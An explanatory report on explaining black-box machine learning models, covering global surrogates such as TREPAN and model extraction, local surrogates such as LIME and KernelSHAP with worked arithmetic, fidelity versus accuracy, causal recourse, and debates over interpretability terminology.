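# Explaining black-box machine learning: surrogate models, and whether interpretability is a science or a set of tools

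## Black boxes, explanations and the two disputes

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases. For example, a lender can collect the records of several thousand former borrowers, showing each person's income, debt, postcode and whether they repaid. The lender then runs a program that searches for a formula linking the first three items to repayment. The formula gives every new applicant a score. Income, debt and postcode are the model's features, or inputs, and the score is its output.

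Many machine learning models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make them understandable. A common method is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the black box, called the target model, and to read the surrogate as an explanation.

### How a model becomes a black box

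Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Some models meet both conditions.

Neural networks are the usual example of complexity. A neural network multiplies its input by learned numbers, called weights, in many layers, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability. Even if nobody is hiding anything, an engineer at the lender could print out every weight and still have no idea why one applicant scored 580 and another 640.

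An Austrian case illustrates secrecy. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet declined to give details and claimed that the algorithm was a trade secret, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* recounts. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing rights. The judges added that merely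 handing over the algorithm would not be an intelligible explanation, so a system can remain too complex to understand even after it is disclosed.

When a complicated model is open to inspection, analysts at least know which variables go in and what form the calculation takes. Outsiders may be unable even to submit test cases to a secret model, and without its outputs they can't fit a surrogate. Rudin also points out that a very simple secret model would be easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated.

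### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The lender could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, one built so that people can follow its reasoning. This could be a list of four or five rules, including one that refuses anyone with both a recent missed payment and debt above half their yearly income. Or the lender could keep its black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Post-hoc explanations include surrogates, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. Feature attributions give each feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to an output. Counterfactual explanations name a change that would have reversed the decision ("with €5,000 less debt you would have qualified"). The European judges suggested something like a counterfactual when they proposed telling customers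 to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

There is no sharp line between the two approaches. Logistic regression, a standard formula in credit scoring, is generally considered interpretable, but *Methods Overview* notes that an analyst has to transform its coefficients before they mean much to a reader. That transformation is already a step after training.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all applicants, while a local explanation covers one applicant's score. A global surrogate is a simple model meant to approximate the black box over the whole range of inputs. A local surrogate is meant to do so only for inputs close to a single case, and LIME is the best-known method for producing one.

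Fidelity, which is easy to confuse with accuracy, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true outcomes, which for the lender means who repaid. A surrogate that perfectly matches an inaccurate model is just as inaccurate. Suppose the black box predicts repayment correctly for 80 of 100 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of the five disagreements fall on applicants the black box got right.

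In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make a related distinction between predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is more demanding than fidelity, since two formulas can compute the same outputs in different ways.

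### Questions about the model and questions about the world

Suppose an applicant writes a different postcode on the form and the score goes up. This shows that the model's score depends on the postcode, but no amount of experimenting with the form will settle whether moving house makes people more likely to repay. The postcode may be in the formula only because people in some districts happen to have steadier incomes.

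Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, put this difference into symbols. Recourse is advice on how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. In their model the score is a weighted sum, w · x, where x lists the applicant's features and w the lender's weights. An action by the applicant changes the features by Δx, including any knock-on effects of one feature on another, and changes the applicant's real ability to repay by Δy. The score therefore changes by w · Δx, while Δy for a given action does not depend on the lender's weights. A false postcode can make w · Δx large and leave Δy at zero. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If enough people follow such advice, the scores stop tracking repayment, the lender has to retrain the model, and the advice no longer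 works.

Real credit scores have this weakness. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, which does not fundamentally improve their ability to pay a debt.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call the two results "acceptance", a change in the prediction, and "improvement", a change in the underlying state. Their example is a hospital that admits untested visitors according to their predicted risk of having Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but the drops don't change whether the visitor is infected. The hospital could make its model rely less on symptoms, but this might reduce its accuracy because symptoms do predict infection.

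The same gap appears when scientists train a model to learn about nature. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A correct explanation of the model would be that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A hospital that took this as a fact about asthma and used the model to decide who needed care first would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

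Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap by themselves. They describe a chain from a phenomenon to a model that predicts it, and then to an explanation of the model. Researchers check the model for reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and they check the explanation for faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses the causal structure of the phenomenon, so even perfect results on both would not show whether the model produces its outputs in the same way that the phenomenon produces the outcomes. A scientist can get only a candidate hypothesis from the chain, and that hypothesis still needs outside support, such as an established theory or an experiment.

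*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that some interpretation methods do provide information about the phenomenon, though without additional assumptions they reveal only associations. This position is closer to Oh and Jin's than it sounds, because they do not count merely predictive regularities as structure.

All of this applies to interpretable models too. If the lender's rule list contains a postcode, anyone can see it, but the list doesn't show whether moving house would help. Anyone who interprets a model in place of the data must assume that the model's form reflects the world, as *Methods Overview* warns, and must justify that assumption separately.

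### An unsettled vocabulary

Lipton's essay is the early statement that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. Researchers were calling their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either they all agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". A survey of the literature pointed to the second.

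Lipton divides transparency, which concerns how a model works, into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that it always reaches a single solution. Post-hoc interpretability, which Lipton treats separately, means drawing useful information from a model, possibly without explaining how it works.

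A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear formula with thousands of features has a well-understood training procedure, but no one can hold it in mind, and a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even the meaning of a single weight can depend on which other features are included. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age is also a feature. People give reasons for their decisions while their brains remain opaque, so they are interpretable post hoc but not transparent. Lipton recommends that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

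Ten years later, researchers still define these terms differently. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) compare definitions from thirteen publications. One equates interpretability with explainability. Another defines interpretability as dependent on the individual reader and explainability as a property of the algorithm. In a third, explaining means describing the mechanism behind an output, and interpreting means relating the output to the user's goals.

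The definitions conflict most clearly between Rudin and a recent review for physicists. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean methods applied to a black box that is not interpretable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure and "explainability" to mean the further step of connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. Under the review's definitions, a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable.

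This report follows Rudin's usage closely. An "interpretable" model is one whose own reasoning people can understand. "Explanation" means a post-hoc explanation unless the context shows otherwise, and calling something an explanation does not imply that it succeeds. "Interpretability" on its own means the whole field.

### The two disputes

One dispute is over whether a surrogate explains the black box it imitates. The surrogate might be a short list of rules that gives nearly every applicant the same answer as a lender's black box. People who build surrogates generally treat a close match as a good reason to read the simple model in place of the complicated one. Rudin replies that "explanation" is the wrong word for such an approximation, and that people should build interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions.

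The other dispute is about whether interpretability is a science or a set of tools. In *Machine Learning Interpretability: A Science rather than a tool*, Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) argue that a discipline is defined by its questions rather than its instruments. They give the example of astrophysics, which uses spectroscopes but is the study of what stars are made of. They argue that interpretability should likewise start with a set of questions and choose methods to suit them.

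Others start from the methods. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats post-hoc explanations as statistics that summarise a function, much as an average summarises a set of numbers. On this view, they are statistics whether or not anyone can interpret them or finds them useful. *Methods Overview* takes a practical approach, calling interpretability a fuzzy concept and inviting readers to mix and match.

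The refused loan applicant shows how the disputes connect. The applicant may want to improve the next application or to contest this decision. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions both aims together. König and colleagues argue that an explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect the model's actual rationale, while advice for improving the next application has to account for causes in the world and can leave out much of the model.

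Suppose the black box uses the postcode, but a surrogate reaches 95% fidelity with income alone because income and postcode are correlated in the data. A branch manager can use this surrogate to forecast how many applications the black box will approve next month, but it would mislead an applicant who suspects that their postcode counted against them, because it leaves the postcode out. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary applications would not expose this fault, but changing only the postcode would, because the black box's score would change and the surrogate's would not. Whether the surrogate counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the explanation is for and how somebody checks it. Someone who thinks of interpretability as a set of tools will ask whether the surrogate serves the manager's purpose or the applicant's, while someone who thinks of it as a science will ask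 what hypothesis about the black box the surrogate represents and which observation would disprove it.

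## Global surrogates: one simple model for the whole black box

To build a global surrogate, the lender could run its neural network on a few thousand applications, record the decisions, and train a small decision tree to predict them. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ("Is income above €30,000?"), and each path ends in a prediction, called a leaf. Staff would read the tree to learn how the network behaves, but the network would still make the decisions.

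Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, argue for global surrogates by comparing them with two alternatives. A company can deploy an interpretable model instead of a complex one, but they think this often reduces accuracy. Or it can explain each of the complex model's predictions separately, but then a data scientist has to check the explanations one by one. With a global surrogate, the company keeps its accurate model and the data scientist checks only the surrogate. This works only if the surrogate closely approximates the complex model. When it does, they write, "the interpretable model mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", which is a stronger claim than that the outputs match.

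*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts the objection that a simple copy of a complicated model must be partly false, but argues that a completely accurate explanation would be as opaque as the model itself. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are false in places, and the essay argues that explanations of machine learning need not meet a stricter standard, provided that somebody bounds and validates the simplification. *Annexe 3*, official guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists surrogates among its supplementary explanation strategies and describes them as understandable proxies for opaque systems.

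### Building and scoring a surrogate

*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for asking questions about a model's decisions, gives the basic recipe in a few lines of Python. The analyst chooses a set of inputs, runs the black box on them and records its outputs. The analyst then fits a decision tree, here with at most three levels of questions, to those outputs instead of the true outcomes, such as who actually repaid a loan. Next, the analyst compares the tree with the black box on inputs held back from the fitting, since a tree can memorise the inputs it has seen. If the match is close enough, the analyst reads the tree, although there is no agreed threshold for how close it must be.

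A rule list or a weighted sum can replace the tree. Some programs search for the best possible tree or rule list of a given size. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that analysts could use these programs to build surrogates by giving them the black box's outputs as labels. If even the best small tree matched the black box poorly, the analyst would know that the cause was the size limit, not a poor search.

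There are two common measures of fidelity. Write f(x) for the black box's output on input x and g(x) for the surrogate's. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of matching labels:

fidelity = (number of held-out inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of held-out inputs)

For numerical scores, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − mean f)²

The top sum adds up the squared gaps between the two models' scores, and the bottom sum adds up the squared gaps that would remain if the surrogate gave everybody the black box's average score. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than repeating the average, and a negative value is worse. Suppose the black box gives three applicants 500, 600 and 700, and the surrogate gives them 520, 600 and 680. The top sum is 800, the bottom sum is 20,000, and R² is 0.96.

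### What a fidelity of 92% leaves open

Suppose a black box is right on 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 920. The surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 82% to 98%, depending on how many of the 80 disagreements the surrogate gets right.

Average fidelity also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Suppose the black box rejects 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 80 disagreements are among them. Fidelity is then 40% in that group and about 98% (880 of 900) among everyone else. The surrogate would have approved most of the people the lender rejected, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

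In this example, a "tree" with no splits that approved everybody would agree with the black box on 900 applicants, or 90%. The surrogate's 92% is only two points better, and R² reflects how small that improvement is. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the top sum is 80 and the bottom sum is 90, so R² is 0.11. A share of matching labels means little unless the analyst also reports how well a constant answer would do.

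Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for uneven fidelity in real data. They trained black boxes on four datasets, fitted small trees and additive models (sums of one curve per feature) to them, and measured how far fidelity in the worst-served group fell below overall fidelity. The largest gap was 13.5 percentage points, for an additive model that imitated a neural network on law students' bar exam results, with students divided into five racial groups. On the other three datasets the gap never exceeded 1.5 points, so a large gap is worth checking for but is not the rule. The worst-served group was not always the minority, and refitting the trees on data with equal numbers from each group did not reliably help.

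### TREPAN: growing a tree by questioning a network

An ordinary tree-growing program has less data to work with as it moves down the tree. If it starts with 400 records and each question splits them evenly, each branch has only about 12 records after five questions, and the program must use those to choose the sixth.

Craven and Shavlik found a way around this in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the trained network as a black-box oracle. It generates new inputs and uses the network's outputs as labels, so labelled examples are practically unlimited.

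TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly expands the leaf n that has the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs and matches the network on 80% of them gets 0.06. It goes ahead of a leaf that receives 5% of inputs and matches on half of them, which gets 0.025. Questions are therefore added where they can repair the most disagreement.

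To choose a question, TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it generates more that satisfy every condition on the path down to it. It finds the best simple question, then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" question, such as whether at least two of these hold: a recent missed payment, debt above half of income, less than a year in the current job. A branch stops growing once enough queries have shown that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

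TREPAN can generate unrealistic examples because it draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data. It can produce, for instance, a 20-year-old with 30 years of work history. The network still makes a prediction for this impossible person, and that prediction helps shape the tree.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the true outcomes.

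| Task | TREPAN's fidelity to the network | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

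The copies were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned from the data, although on the promoter task the difference from C4.5 was not statistically significant. Counting questions somewhat understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because an m-of-n question contains several conditions. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, TREPAN's promoter tree had 23.8 and C4.5's had 11.2. TREPAN's protein-coding tree was still far smaller than C4.5's, with 36 conditions compared with 155.

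### Model extraction: sampling for the deep branches

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani addressed the same problem with a method they called model extraction. It first fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training inputs. Because the clusters can have different centers, the mixture keeps some of the links between features that drawing each feature separately would lose, such as the link between age and years of work.

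The algorithm then grows a tree one question at a time. For each leaf, it draws a fixed number of new inputs (1,000 in the main experiment) from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on the path to that leaf. The black box labels these inputs, and the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of inputs with each label. The impurity is 0.5 for an even split between two labels, 0.18 for a 90–10 split and 0 when all the labels agree.

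Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, an earlier method from 1996, also generated new inputs, but drew them from the whole input space and discarded those that did not reach a given branch. If one input in a thousand reaches a deep branch, getting 1,000 usable examples this way takes about a million draws, compared with 1,000 when drawing from within the branch.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. This guarantees that the tree is stable, but not that it matches the black box, since a seven-node tree can be a poor copy however much data is used to build it. Stability improved only partly. With 20,000 samples, two runs of the algorithm placed the same question at 67% of corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for the older method.

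Their trees matched the target model better than CART, another standard tree program, on all twelve additional test problems, though often only slightly. When the target was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on breast cancer data, their trees scored 0.957 and CART scored 0.945, where 1 is perfect. On a small prostate cancer dataset, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

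The patterns researchers found by reading the trees are probably better evidence for the method than these margins. One tree imitated a random forest that predicted diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classed those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician who looked at the tree knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have acted on their diabetes risk as well. The researchers confirmed that the forest contained the same pattern. None of these diagnoses ranked among the top 40 features by overall influence, because the effect held only within that subgroup. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, scoring 0.24 on the same scale, so a surrogate can be informative even about a bad model.

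A shorter workshop version, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), shows that small trees can expose a faulty input but can also omit a feature that affects predictions. The researchers trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and included the time until recurrence as an input, which reveals the answer. This input appeared in all ten of the seven-node trees they extracted, and at the top of six. They also extracted trees from ten forests that predicted school grades. Gender appeared in seven of these trees, and in those cases it changed the forest's prediction by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. In the other three cases, it still changed the forest's prediction by an average of 0.25 points. A feature missing from a small surrogate may still affect the black box, but too weakly to be included in the surrogate.

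### Size against fidelity

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the goal of surrogate design as a single quantity to minimise, which in simplified form is

misfit(g) + λ × size(g)

Size might be the number of leaves, with λ as the penalty for each one. If λ is half a percentage point of fidelity, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes more than five disagreements per 1,000 applicants. The right λ depends on how much the reader can take in, so it can't be calculated.

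The trade-off is clear in a controller that Bastani and colleagues trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. A seven-node tree reduced it to one rule: push right when both the pole's velocity and its angle exceed certain thresholds. This rule scored about 152 points, compared with 200 for the original controller. A 31-node tree scored 190, though it chose the same action as the controller in only 86.8% of test cases.

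A simple case shows why matching a black box can take so many leaves. Suppose a black box approves applicants whenever income exceeds debt, both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of the two. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary between approval and rejection is a diagonal line. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. In an evenly spaced staircase with L leaves, each leaf misclassifies a triangle with two sides of length 1/L and an area of 1/(2L²). Together, the L triangles contain 1/(2L) of the applicants. Ten leaves therefore give 95% fidelity, 50 give 99%, and 500 give 99.9%. A person can follow ten leaves but not 500, even though the black box's rule only compares two numbers.

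A weighted sum would have matched this black box perfectly with two terms. But to choose a surrogate of the right form, the analyst must know something about the black box's form, and with a real black box they usually don't. A single surrogate may also blur together regions where the black box behaves differently, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends marking where the surrogate is unreliable.

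A single decision tree can always copy a random forest exactly. The thresholds in the forest's trees divide the range of inputs into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. If feature j has h_j thresholds, the number of boxes is the product of (h_j + 1) over all features. Ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion boxes. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest tree that agrees with the forest in every box. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a given tree is a perfect copy is NP-hard. In the worst case, the copy's depth is the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees, so ten trees with three levels each could require a path of 30 questions. But their algorithm found the smallest copy for many practical datasets, and the copies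 were usually shallower than the worst case.

A smaller model is also not always easier to read. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a 31-node tree and a much shorter rule list, both fitted to the diabetes forest. One question required them to work out which parts of the model applied to a particular kind of patient. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the rule list, where a rule applies only if none of the rules above it do.

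### Global surrogates in 2025 and 2026

Small trees are still used for modest targets. *Enhancing Blood–Brain Barrier Penetration Prediction by Machine Learning-Based Integration* fitted one to a random forest that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The tree used four molecular measures and matched 85% of the forest's predictions. The paper describes this as sufficient for estimating the forest's output, though the tree differs from the forest on about one prediction in seven.

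*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extended the approach to language models, extracting rules from models that judge whether text is harmful. The rules for one judge agreed with it between 71% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, so fidelity measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a surrogate's fidelity grows with its size for language models trained to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary messages. Averaged over six tasks, a rule with one variable matched 76.7% of the model's decisions, two variables matched 81.1%, and 16 matched 88.8%. Always giving the model's more common answer would have matched between 50% and 57%, depending on the task, so most of the gain came from the first variable. However, these variables are readings of the model's internal activity,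 so the method needs more access than an ordinary surrogate does. On the five tasks where a comparison was possible, rules based on 32 words in the text matched 74.6% of decisions, while rules based on 16 internal variables matched 91.6%.

Gao and colleagues also refitted their 16-variable rules to the correct labels instead of the model's decisions, keeping the same variables. Fidelity fell only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.7%. Two models that are both usually right will agree most of the time whether or not one has copied the other. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, they must agree on at least 80%. Checking whether the surrogate repeats the target's mistakes is a more informative test. On 281 texts that the language models had misclassified, the original rules made the same mistake 66.2% of the time and the refitted ones 63.7%.

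The closest match in recent work came from much longer surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It could see only the models' predictions and wrote each surrogate as a sum of simple terms. These surrogates had a median of 128 terms and a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term surrogate that the researchers fitted by a standard method. Tripling the length removed about 40% of the remaining error. The match was weakest for neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941, where the typical error would turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 57%. Liu and Yang describe the result as testable, not as an account that a clinician could read at a glance.

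A surrogate can match the black box even more closely if nobody needs to read it. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) trained sets of decision trees to imitate large models of patient records, and one type kept between 98.8% and 99.6% of the original's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. This measures accuracy, not fidelity, since two models can rank patients equally well overall and still disagree about individuals. In computer security, copying someone else's model by querying it is called "model extraction". *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an extraction attack that reconstructs forests from the counterfactual explanations a service gives its users, and certifies that the copy behaves identically on every input. When a large forest contains many redundant trees, the exact copy can be a single, more compact tree.

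## Local surrogates: a simple model around one prediction

A global surrogate tends to be either too large to read or wrong about many applicants. A local surrogate can do better because a function that is complicated overall may be simple near one input.

Suppose a lender's score climbs steeply with income up to €30,000 and levels off after €60,000. No straight line fits the whole curve, but the curve is nearly straight around an income of €20,000 and around one of €80,000. For smooth curves, the error of a straight line shrinks quickly as the neighbourhood gets smaller. For example, the tangent to y = x² at x = 1 is off by 0.25 when x is 0.5 away from that point, and by only 0.01 when x is 0.1 away.

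The neighbourhood can also be too small. A random forest's output is constant within a single box, so a line fitted there would have a coefficient of zero for every feature. Those coefficients are correct for the box but don't help the applicant. Analysts have to choose the neighbourhood's size themselves, making it large enough for the output to change but small enough for a simple model to follow the change. Many of the difficulties with local surrogates come from this choice.

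### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned the idea into a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the black box's outputs.

LIME first represents the input as a list of on/off features that a person can understand. For a text, each feature is whether a given word is present. For a photograph, each feature is whether a patch of similar pixels has its original colours or is plain grey. The black box may use different features, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.

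Next, LIME makes variations on the input. For each one, it picks at random how many features to keep and which ones, switches off the rest, rebuilds a full text or image, and records the black box's output. Finally, it fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

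explanation of x = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input and f is the black box. G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small trees, and g is one member of it. The function π_x gives each variation its weight, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted variations, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total as small as possible. In the version that most people use, the first term and the weights are

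L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is a variation in its full form, z′ is the same variation as a list of ones and zeros, D is a measure of distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. The penalty Ω is zero for sums with up to K terms and infinite for longer ones. Searching for the best K terms exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits the ones that remain.

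One example in the paper is a model that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned from the message headers, and its accuracy gave no reason to suspect this.

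To check whether LIME finds the features that a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that each used at most ten words per review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words that these models relied on. The test was favourable to LIME, though, because the models were simple and based their predictions on which words appear in a review, which is also how LIME represents text.

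Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. Greying out patches of an image cannot explain a model that calls sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every patch. And if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it. The researchers suggest measuring how closely the weighted sum matches the black box on LIME's variations of the input, and showing the result to the user.

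"Why Should I Trust You?" also partly answers a complaint that Bastani and colleagues later made, that somebody has to check local explanations one at a time. Its procedure ranks features by how much weight they carry across many explanations, then repeatedly picks the prediction whose explanation adds the most important features that the reader has not yet seen. For a given number of explanations, the procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The paper's experiments used it to help people choose between models.

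### One applicant, two features

Suppose an applicant has a steady job and a clean payment record. The black box gives a score of 0.9 when both features are present, 0.2 with either one alone, and 0.1 with neither. The linear surrogate is

g = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. It can't match all four outputs, because adding a clean record raises the score by 0.7 for someone with a steady job and by 0.1 for someone without one. A weighted sum has to use a single number for both cases.

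If all four variations count equally, each coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average without it:

(0.9 + 0.2)/2 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40

Now let the weights fall with distance, as they do in LIME. The applicant's actual input gets 1, each variation with one feature missing gets 0.5, and the variation with both missing gets 0.1. In the best fit, each coefficient is 0.58 and the starting value is −0.30, so it predicts a score of −0.30 for someone with neither feature, while the black box would give that person 0.1.

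Both fits are arithmetically correct. The second gives more weight to the region around the applicant, where losing one feature lowers the prediction by 0.7, and less to the region where a single feature adds 0.1. If the weight of the variation with neither feature shrank to zero, the coefficients would rise to 0.70. The applicant and the black box are the same in both fits, but the explanation changes with how much weight the analyst gives to distant cases.

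### KernelSHAP: weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a way to set the weights. They start from three requirements for any explanation that gives each feature a score and adds the scores up. The total must equal the black box's output for the input. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. If the black box changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players.

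With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The applicant's two features have two orders. If the job comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, a contribution of 0.1. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.7. The average is 0.40, and the payment record gets 0.40 by the same reasoning. Together with the starting score of 0.1, they add up to 0.9.

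Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exactly these numbers if its complexity penalty is zero and its weights are

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. They call the resulting method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when every feature is present and when none is, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly at both ends. In the example, it must therefore start at 0.1 and reach 0.9, and the best fit splits the remaining 0.8 equally.

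| Features present | Black box | Equal weights | Weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Coefficient of each feature | | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| R² over the four cases | | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

KernelSHAP matches the black box exactly on the applicant's real input, but it gives 0.50 to someone with only one of the two features, while the black box gives that person 0.20. Its coefficients equal those of the equal-weights fit only because there are two features. For example, if a score is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, the equal-weights fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.25, while KernelSHAP gives each its Shapley value, 0.33.

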